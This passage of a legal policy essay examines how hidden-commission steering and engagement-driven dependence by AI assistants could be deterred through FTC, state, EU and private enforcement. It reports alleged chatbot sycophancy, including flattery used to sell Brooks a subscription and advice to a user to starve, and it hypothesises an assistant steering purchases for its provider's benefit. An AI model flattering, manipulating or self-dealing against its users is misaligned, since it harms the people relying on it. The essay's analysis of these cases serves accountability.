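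The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A provider caught taking hidden commissions might only have to stop, and could keep most or all of its $150 million. Steering would then be profitable even if the provider were certain to be caught.

The FTC has much greater powers when it is enforcing an existing order or a specific law. A company that breaks an order or a specific rule can owe about $53,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, over claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC could seek that money because Congress had passed an online subscription law that allows penalties and refunds. A loyalty statute could give the FTC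 the same powers over hidden commissions.

The agency is also small. In its 2026 budget request, it planned for about 1,100 staff to police mergers, fraud and privacy across most of the economy. It could investigate a few large assistants thoroughly but not regularly test every product on the market.

A further limit is that, since June 2026, the president can fire FTC commissioners without good cause. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains that the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that for 91 years had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from such dismissals. President Trump had fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports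 that the only reason she received was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

A president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner for investigating a company he favours or for refusing to investigate one he dislikes, which makes the agency's enforcement harder to predict. Even before the ruling, the FTC changed course in line with White House policy. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, citing the administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI development.

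### The state suits against AI companies

State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and their consumer protection laws usually allow penalties for a first violation. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and delusional replies. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character.AI the following month. By mid-November, 11 states had sued an AI company over chatbots or other AI systems.

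| State | Defendant and date | Main legal theories | Role of sycophancy or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character.AI, January 2026 | Violations of consumer protection and data protection laws | Manipulation of children is a main allegation |
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | A separate part of the complaint |
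| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI, October 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, misuse of children's data | Evidence that OpenAI manipulated users |
| California | OpenAI, November 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, public nuisance | The suit focuses on the testing of advanced models |

In a pending lawsuit, Kentucky accuses Character.AI of persuading users to reveal private thoughts and then manipulating them. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* says the state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. In October the attorney general released passages of the complaint that had been redacted from the public version. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes one in which a chatbot advised a user worried about their weight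 to starve for a week or two. The passage is evidence of a dangerous product, but such a cruel reply does little to show that the company was trying to keep its customers.

Florida makes the most detailed argument about disloyalty. Part of its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of enriching itself "at the Expense of Users". The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with people, imitate friendship and suggest new topics because longer conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. It cites a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no".

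That ratio, like a transcript full of flattery, is weak evidence of disloyalty, because many questions deserve a "yes". The complaint's account of Allan Brooks is more useful because it connects flattery to a payment. According to Florida, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he was making a historic mathematical discovery, then told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory. He bought one at once. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. Florida would still need internal documents to show that OpenAI intended such sales or knowingly allowed them.

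Florida's legal theory largely follows the FTC's unfairness test. The state argues that the harms are substantial, that users cannot reasonably avoid them and that ChatGPT's benefits do not outweigh them. It seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state also seeks refunds and OpenAI's profits.

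OpenAI's first success was delaying the case, which went to federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

The eight states that sued OpenAI together on 14 October share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, but each state filed in its own court. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as signs that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. With Florida's case, nine courts may now consider much the same claims. OpenAI could win in some and lose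 in others, and a single win would not end the litigation.

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A victory would set a precedent for suing AI companies over what they say about safety, but it would do little to establish that encouraging dependence is unlawful.

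None of these suits alleges a breach of a duty of loyalty, and no court appears to have decided yet whether any of the companies broke the law.

### What the states won from Meta

The states have gone further against social media companies. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026) reports that the *K.G.M.* verdict came one day later. The New Mexico award was almost 90 times Meta's $4.2 million share in that case. State law allowed up to $5,000 per violation and did not require the jury to decide what had made each child ill. The total equals the maximum penalty for 75,000 violations.

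A larger group of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled in its second week. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms for users under 18 that include:

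- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no display of how many likes a post has received
- an option to see a feed that is not personalised.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal information and can report concerns to the attorneys general. Meta must also stop making misleading statements about its safety features. If the states obtained similar terms from the maker of an AI companion, an auditor could check what the companion's training rewarded, which few users will be able to do.

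Under its settlement over social media claims, Meta owes $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

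Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on the day she received it. Daily Journal reports that she doubted that the conditional payments would ever come due and worried about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them. But she declined to prolong the case "for a tweak".

It is uncertain whether the sum will deter anyone. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states whose claims went to trial had sought about $200 billion for themselves alone. The guaranteed amount is about 6% of that. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Education Week, 2026), so if it pays in equal instalments, the settlement will cost it about two days of revenue a year.

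A better comparison is with what Meta earned from children. Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram made about $4.8 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022. The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, a quarter of that. Compulsive design was probably responsible for only part of the $4.8 billion, so the settlement could be more or less than Meta gained from that design. If the limits on use reduce the time teenagers spend on Meta's platforms, they could cost the company more than the payments.

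The settlement pays the states rather than the people who became ill. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, earmarked for young people's mental health, but its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. An adult like the user in the dependence case would get no money or protection from a settlement like this one.

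### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has a rule aimed directly at manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
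- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The dependence case could meet this test. A companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving may impair her judgement, and the Act's preamble recognises psychological harm that builds up over time. A regulator would have to show that the techniques were manipulative and that serious harm was likely, but not that the provider meant to hurt her. An ordinary warm conversation would not be enough. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, though loneliness alone may not qualify.

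The steering case fits the ban less well. Financial loss can count as significant harm, but $25 is a small loss for one buyer. A regulator could add up the losses across buyers, since the ban also refers to harm to a group, though the provider would dispute that reading. If the assistant silently bought the more expensive item, the provider could also argue that the assistant had not distorted any decision by the buyer.

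The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $14 billion, more than the guaranteed part of the American settlement. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. The European Commission's AI Office can supervise an assistant if the same company provides both the assistant and its underlying general-purpose model, as is true of most of the largest assistants.

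No authority appears to have fined anyone under the ban on manipulation. The best-known European penalty involving an AI companion came under data protection law. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had failed to keep children off the service.

### Capture, delay, politics and limited knowledge

A standard objection to relying on regulators is capture, in which an industry gains influence over the agency meant to control it. The cancellation of the Rytr order is consistent with capture, but it could equally reflect a sincere belief that the order held back useful software. Attorneys general across many states are harder to capture than a single agency. Both Republican and Democratic attorneys general have sued OpenAI, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the Meta settlement as part of a bipartisan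 coalition of 51.

Delay is a more serious problem, though private suits are slow too. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in 2021 and settled almost five years later. K.G.M. and the states both sued in 2023, and she won her verdict five months before the states settled. But Meta is appealing that verdict, while the states' settlement is already a court judgment. A provider could earn a great deal from a hidden commission in five years, so public enforcement would have to recover past profits to deter the practice.

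Politics affects the FTC most. After *Slaughter*, its interest in a given company may depend on who is president. Attorneys general have political motives too, since most run for election and many later seek higher office. Publicity from suing a famous company may help a campaign even if the case is weak. Having many enforcers prevents a company from escaping them all by winning one party's favour, but the company may face inconsistent demands.

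Shavell's theory suggests that regulators' limited knowledge is a problem mainly when they regulate AI companions. The Meta settlement relies on a daily time limit, which is the kind of fixed rule we would expect from an enforcer who can't tell which users are at risk. The auditor may help the states learn more, but only about a company they have already sued.

Even an enforcer with strong powers has to choose what to investigate. The state suits arose from suicides, violence, unsafe testing and the collection of children's data, all of which attract complaints and press coverage. An unnoticed overcharge attracts neither, and no state has yet sued an AI company over hidden commissions.

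## Laws that combine private suits with public enforcement

Lawmakers can let both users and the government enforce a duty of loyalty, and each can bring cases that the other misses. American law already combines private and public enforcement to protect people's savings.

### Retirement plans and securities

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) makes the people who control a retirement plan's money fiduciaries. If they are disloyal, the Labor Department or a worker in the plan can sue to make them restore the plan's losses and hand over their profits. The department can also inspect a plan's records without suing. It recovered about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2024, partly by resolving workers' complaints informally.

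Private lawyers have brought most of the suits over excessive retirement plan fees. They can find these cases because the law makes plans publish annual accounts and makes service providers disclose their charges to the employer. Workers who sue for fiduciary breach must send the Labor Department a copy of the complaint, and the department may join the case or support the other side. In 2025 it supported HP against employees suing over the company's use of forfeited retirement contributions, but the employees did not need its permission to continue.

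Mellman and Sanzenbacher (2018) thought lawsuits had probably helped to lower retirement plan fees, but warned that fear of being sued might keep employers from offering useful new options. *Cunningham* made it easier for workers to get past a motion to dismiss, and Justice Samuel Alito warned in that case that the cost of pretrial disclosure might then push employers to settle meritless claims.

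In securities law, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can both sue a company that lies about its business, but they often pursue different cases. Cox, Thomas and Kiku (2003) found that the SEC had also acted in only about 15% of the settled class actions they studied. Velikonja (2015) found that the SEC's compensation funds often paid investors who had no practical way to sue. Choi and Pritchard (2016) found that top executives resigned more often in cases that only private lawyers pursued than in cases that only the SEC pursued, which suggests that private lawyers chose their targets at least as well as the SEC did.

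In 1995, Congress tried to filter out weak securities suits by requiring more detailed complaints and postponing discovery until a complaint survived a motion to dismiss. Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009) found no evidence that the law deterred suits that settle for token sums. It did seem to deter more substantial suits where there was no obvious public sign of fraud, such as corrected accounts. A hidden commission leaves no such sign either, so the same requirements in a loyalty statute could block suits by buyers whom an AI assistant had steered.

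Securities law relies much more on the SEC to enforce duties of loyalty than duties of honesty. Investment advisers are fiduciaries under a 1940 statute, but in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) the Supreme Court held that the statute lets clients cancel the adviser's contract and recover their fees, but not sue for their losses. Under that rule, users of a free shopping assistant would recover nothing because they paid no fees.

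### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, would give people the right to send an assistant of their choice to shop or manage accounts on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers. In return, the assistant could not act in a way that benefits itself "to the detriment of the user", causes foreseeable harm or defies the user's reasonable expectations. It could not use the user's data for advertising, and it would have to keep records of what it did for the user and show them to the user on request.

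Neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" could waive these duties. That is stricter than agency law, which lets a fully informed principal agree to a side payment. But the draft does not forbid every side payment. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Mark Warner's office says an assistant might earn money from affiliate links if it does not put its own interests above the user's.

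The steering provider would fail that test, because its buyers pay $25 too much, but it would have two technical defences. First, the draft covers only assistants that deal with a large platform, so one that bought from small retailers' own websites might not be covered. Second, the draft prohibits conduct that benefits the assistant, which is software and earns nothing. A court would probably read this to include conduct that benefits the provider, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the provider. The provider is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, and 10 million purchases should qualify.

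The records must list the actions the assistant took, but they don't have to include the offers it rejected or the commissions on those offers. A buyer who asked for her records might learn little more than what she bought and how much she paid.

The draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC could seek penalties for a first offence and go straight to court for refunds. In setting a fine, it would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. At about $53,000 each, the theoretical maximum for 10 million buyers is $530 billion. A court would never order that much, but $300 per buyer would come to $3 billion, which would cancel the provider's gain at p = 5%.

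Providers would also have to register with the FTC before their assistants could use the platforms' special interfaces, and the FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules. Losing access to the largest online shops might deter a provider more than a fine would. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that registration may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. She also expects that it will be hard to tell self-dealing from an honest mistake about what a shopper wanted, since people weigh price against quality, status and ethics.

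The draft AI AGENT Act lets users complain to the FTC, but it has no clause that lets them sue or lets state attorneys general enforce it. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced version also describes enforcement by the FTC alone. The omission of a private right of action looks deliberate, because the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) says another bill in the same package would create one for victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material but mentions none for the AI AGENT Act. Courts now infer a right to sue only when they find evidence that Congress intended one.

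Buyers in California might be able to sue indirectly under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed that statute's own private right of action. Buyers steered by an AI assistant could try the same approach, but the Unfair Competition Law limits what private plaintiffs can recover.

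The bill has made little progress. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner is the only sponsor and the bill went to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### A model statute with more enforcers

*A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) sets out a model state law for companies that hold people's data, including most providers of AI assistants. Its main duty forbids companies from using data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. A conflict exists when the company's benefits are disproportionate to the risk those people bear. Narrower duties under this one cover collecting data, personalising services, giving outsiders access, influencing choices and managing contact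 between users. These give companies specific rules for common situations, while the broad duty covers tricks that nobody foresaw. The state attorney general could add further narrow duties later.

This structure answers the complaint that loyalty is too vague to enforce. It also makes the duty less strict than a trustee's, since a company may profit at a user's expense until the imbalance becomes disproportionate. A provider that took a secret commission while finding the buyer the best price might not breach the duty.

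The steering provider would probably be liable. It earns $15 by costing each buyer $25, and the narrower duty on influence forbids a company to take unreasonable advantage of someone who reasonably relies on it to act in her interests. The provider's best defence is a clause stating that "first party advertising or marketing does not violate the duty of loyalty". It could argue that its recommendations are marketing within its own app. The buyers would reply that nobody presented the recommendations as marketing, and that a silent purchase isn't marketing at all. A legislature that adopted the model should exclude paid recommendations from that clause.

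The model also helps the lonely user more than existing state chatbot laws do. It protects adults as well as children, and it requires companies to consider harms that include emotional distress and captured attention. She would still have to prove causation to be compensated.

Attorneys general, district attorneys and city lawyers could enforce the model statute immediately, while users could sue from its third year. The delay would give public enforcers time to settle what the duty means. Users could sue alone or as a class for compensation, disgorgement, an injunction and legal fees. Richards and colleagues include restitution so that a user without a measurable loss can still recover what the company gained.

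The model still has two weaknesses. It provides no statutory damages, and it doesn't specify how large civil penalties should be. Even if a court awarded the steered buyers both their $250 million loss and the provider's $150 million profit, steering would be profitable unless p exceeded 37.5%, and the court might reject that award as double recovery. Deterrence would therefore depend on the civil penalties.

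The other weakness is its ban on arbitration clauses, which a state can't enforce where the Federal Arbitration Act applies, as *Concepcion* showed. Congress can make exceptions to the Act, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual assault or harassment go to court despite an arbitration clause. Richards and colleagues planned a federal version of their statute, which could let people who allege disloyalty do the same.

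Another federal proposal, the *Data Care Act of 2025*, would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services and let both the FTC and state attorneys general enforce them, according to congress.wiki.

### The dispute over private rights of action

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues against new rights to sue that let private lawyers collect penalties when nobody was hurt. Goldberg and Hansen would leave the enforcement of AI rules to government lawyers, but they accept that injured people should be able to seek compensation under existing law. Both work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies.

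Their main evidence is Illinois's biometric privacy law. Plaintiffs filed nine suits under it in the year before *Rosenbach* removed the need to show harm, and 134 in the year after. They cite a study that found average payouts of $506 to plaintiffs and $11.5 million to lawyers. The comparison is misleading because the $506 is per person, while the $11.5 million is for lawyers who represented a whole class. The $506 is also about 20 times what each steered buyer lost. The increase in suits shows that the law became easier to use, not that the claims were bad. But the *White Castle* case did expose a drafting failure, which Illinois has since corrected.

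Goldberg and Hansen also argue that government lawyers use better judgement because they don't work for profit. They report that in 2021 California's attorney general said 75% of companies complied after receiving a notice that they were breaking the state's privacy law. That is good evidence that notices work for violations an official can see, such as a missing link on a website, but not that they work for violations officials never find. Goldberg and Hansen note that when Congress created the FTC in 1914, it rejected private suits partly for fear of lawyers "hunting up" cases. But in the steering case, someone has to look for claims because the buyers don't know they have one.

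Some of their other premises are outdated or never applied to this problem. They wrote in 2025 that state AI bills with a private right of action had failed, but California, Oregon and Washington have since enacted chatbot laws that let users sue. They say existing law provides enough remedies, but a buyer may have none if her assistant steers her purchase and discloses this only with a vague "sponsored" label. They also object to suits without injury, but buyers who lost $25 were injured. The objection does cover a user who sues over a secret commission that cost her nothing, though fiduciary law has long allowed such claims.

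Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote the other side's model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They argue that chatbots are products and that their makers should be liable for the harm they cause, like the maker of a faulty airbag. Both public enforcers and users could sue under the bill. A company that misused a user's conversations would owe that user at least $5,000 per violation. A separate section makes providers liable for any injury their chatbots cause, even if the provider took all reasonable care.

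The bill contains no duty of loyalty, but it bans the use of conversations to choose advertisements, and it defines advertisements to include any displayed promotion that a seller pays for. A steered recommendation might qualify. If it does, the provider would owe $50 billion at one violation per buyer, 200 times what the buyers lost. A silent purchase displays no promotion, so the provider might owe nothing for it. The penalty therefore has little connection to the disloyalty, which somewhat supports Goldberg and Hansen's complaint about penalties detached from harm.

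Winters and colleagues also declare that a violation "constitutes an injury in fact". A state court may accept that, but under *TransUnion* a legislature can't create standing in federal court just by declaring an injury. A right to sue also doesn't help users discover a breach. The bill lets them download their own conversations, which would help the lonely user more than the steered buyers.

Large fixed damages attract suits over trivial errors, as critics of private suits argue, and agencies miss profitable wrongs that nobody reports, as supporters argue. Allowing users to sue only over undisclosed conflicts of interest, with one fixed award per user and a cap on the total, would address much of the critics' concern without relying on the FTC alone to catch unreported wrongs.

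### Devices between private and public enforcement

A statute can also combine private and public enforcers more closely. The devices below remove different obstacles, so a legislature could use several together.

**Private suits after an agency finding.** In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had already proved in court that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court let the shareholders rely on that finding instead of proving it again. A similar rule would spare steered buyers from having to prove the breach, and the finding would get their complaint past a motion to dismiss. But most companies settle with agencies without admitting anything. A loyalty statute could require settlements to include agreed facts. It should not require an agency finding before buyers can sue, because an agency could then block every suit by doing nothing.

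**Rewards for whistleblowers.** When a person's information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If the steering provider paid $250 million, an engineer who revealed the hidden instruction could receive at least $25 million. The reward addresses the first obstacle in the steering case, which is discovering the violation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied more than 200 large corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where federal law often rewards them, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. The FTC has no comparable programme, so a loyalty statute would have to create one.

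**Suits on the state's behalf.** Under California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, one employee can sue for penalties that the state could have collected over labour violations against her and her co-workers. She must first notify the state, which can investigate, but she doesn't need a court to certify a class. Most of the money goes to the state. After *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), an employer can make her arbitrate her own claim, but California's courts let her continue with the claims about her co-workers. A consumer version would therefore allow suits over small losses and avoid most of the effect of arbitration clauses, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden commission. California found that the law also attracted weak suits, and in 2024 it sharply reduced penalties for employers that had already taken reasonable steps to comply.

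**Private firms working for attorneys general.** When states sued tobacco companies in the 1990s, they hired private lawyers for a share of the recovery. Under this arrangement, the firms supply money and staff, while the state can still demand documents and is not bound by arbitration clauses. States that hire the same firm can also spread the cost of one investigation over several cases. But a firm paid by percentage has a reason to prefer a large payment to an order that would stop the conduct. Law firms also donate to the campaigns of attorneys general. California's Supreme Court allows such contracts in some public cases if government lawyers control the decisions.

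Safe harbours for audited providers protect honest companies from mistaken liability. Under the draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, a provider certified by an FTC-recognised body is presumed to have complied, though the FTC could rebut that presumption. Goldberg and Hansen want compliance to be a complete defence. Even a rebuttable presumption reverses the fiduciary rule that a conflicted party must prove it acted fairly. Certification is also only as reliable as the audit behind it, and audits of assistants are still immature.

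Edelman (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, apparently because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal. Warner's draft bars a certifier that gets most of its revenue from one provider, but not one that depends on the industry as a whole. In an experiment in India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a common fund. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A loyalty statute could assign and pay auditors the same way, and withdraw the presumption from any provider that hid a commission from its auditor.

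**Time to cure.** A cure period lets a company fix a violation before it faces a suit. This saves everyone money when the breach is accidental, such as a missing notice. But a provider that deliberately steered users could stop when caught and owe nothing, so it would have no reason to stop earlier. The model statute by Richards and colleagues avoids this problem by applying its 30-day period only to users' claims for an injunction, so the provider would still owe money for past violations. The 14 days in Warner's draft apply instead to an assistant that a platform has shut out for failing its security standards.

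The first four devices reinforce one another because p is a product. Suppose rewards doubled the chance of discovery to 40%, outside lawyers raised the chance of a suit to 80%, and agency findings raised the chance of success to 80%. Then p would rise from 5% to about 26%. Compensation alone still wouldn't deter the steering provider, but the award needed to deter it would fall from $3 billion to about $590 million. That would be 2.3 times what the buyers lost instead of 12 times, and courts are much more likely to accept the lower multiple. The percentages are guesses, but modest improvements at each step would greatly reduce the award needed.

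### What federal preemption would remove

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law, could undo much of this. A broad enough law would bar users' claims under state chatbot and consumer protection laws, suits by state attorneys general and perhaps claims for breach of fiduciary duty. If it also gave users no right to sue, only the FTC could still bring cases.

If Congress copied ERISA's preemption of state law along with its duty of loyalty, the lonely user could lose her claim, as a patient did in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). He said he had suffered severe internal bleeding after his employer's health plan refused to pay for the drug his doctor had prescribed. Texas law would have let him sue the plan's administrator for his injuries, but the Supreme Court held that ERISA overrode that law, even though ERISA itself offers little more than the value of the benefit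 the plan refused.

Congress does not appear to have passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on enforcing them. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them, but an executive order can't by itself repeal a state statute.

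Warner's draft doesn't provide for private enforcement, but it would override only state laws that are inconsistent with it. A state could probably still let buyers whom an AI assistant has steered sue for breach of the same duty.
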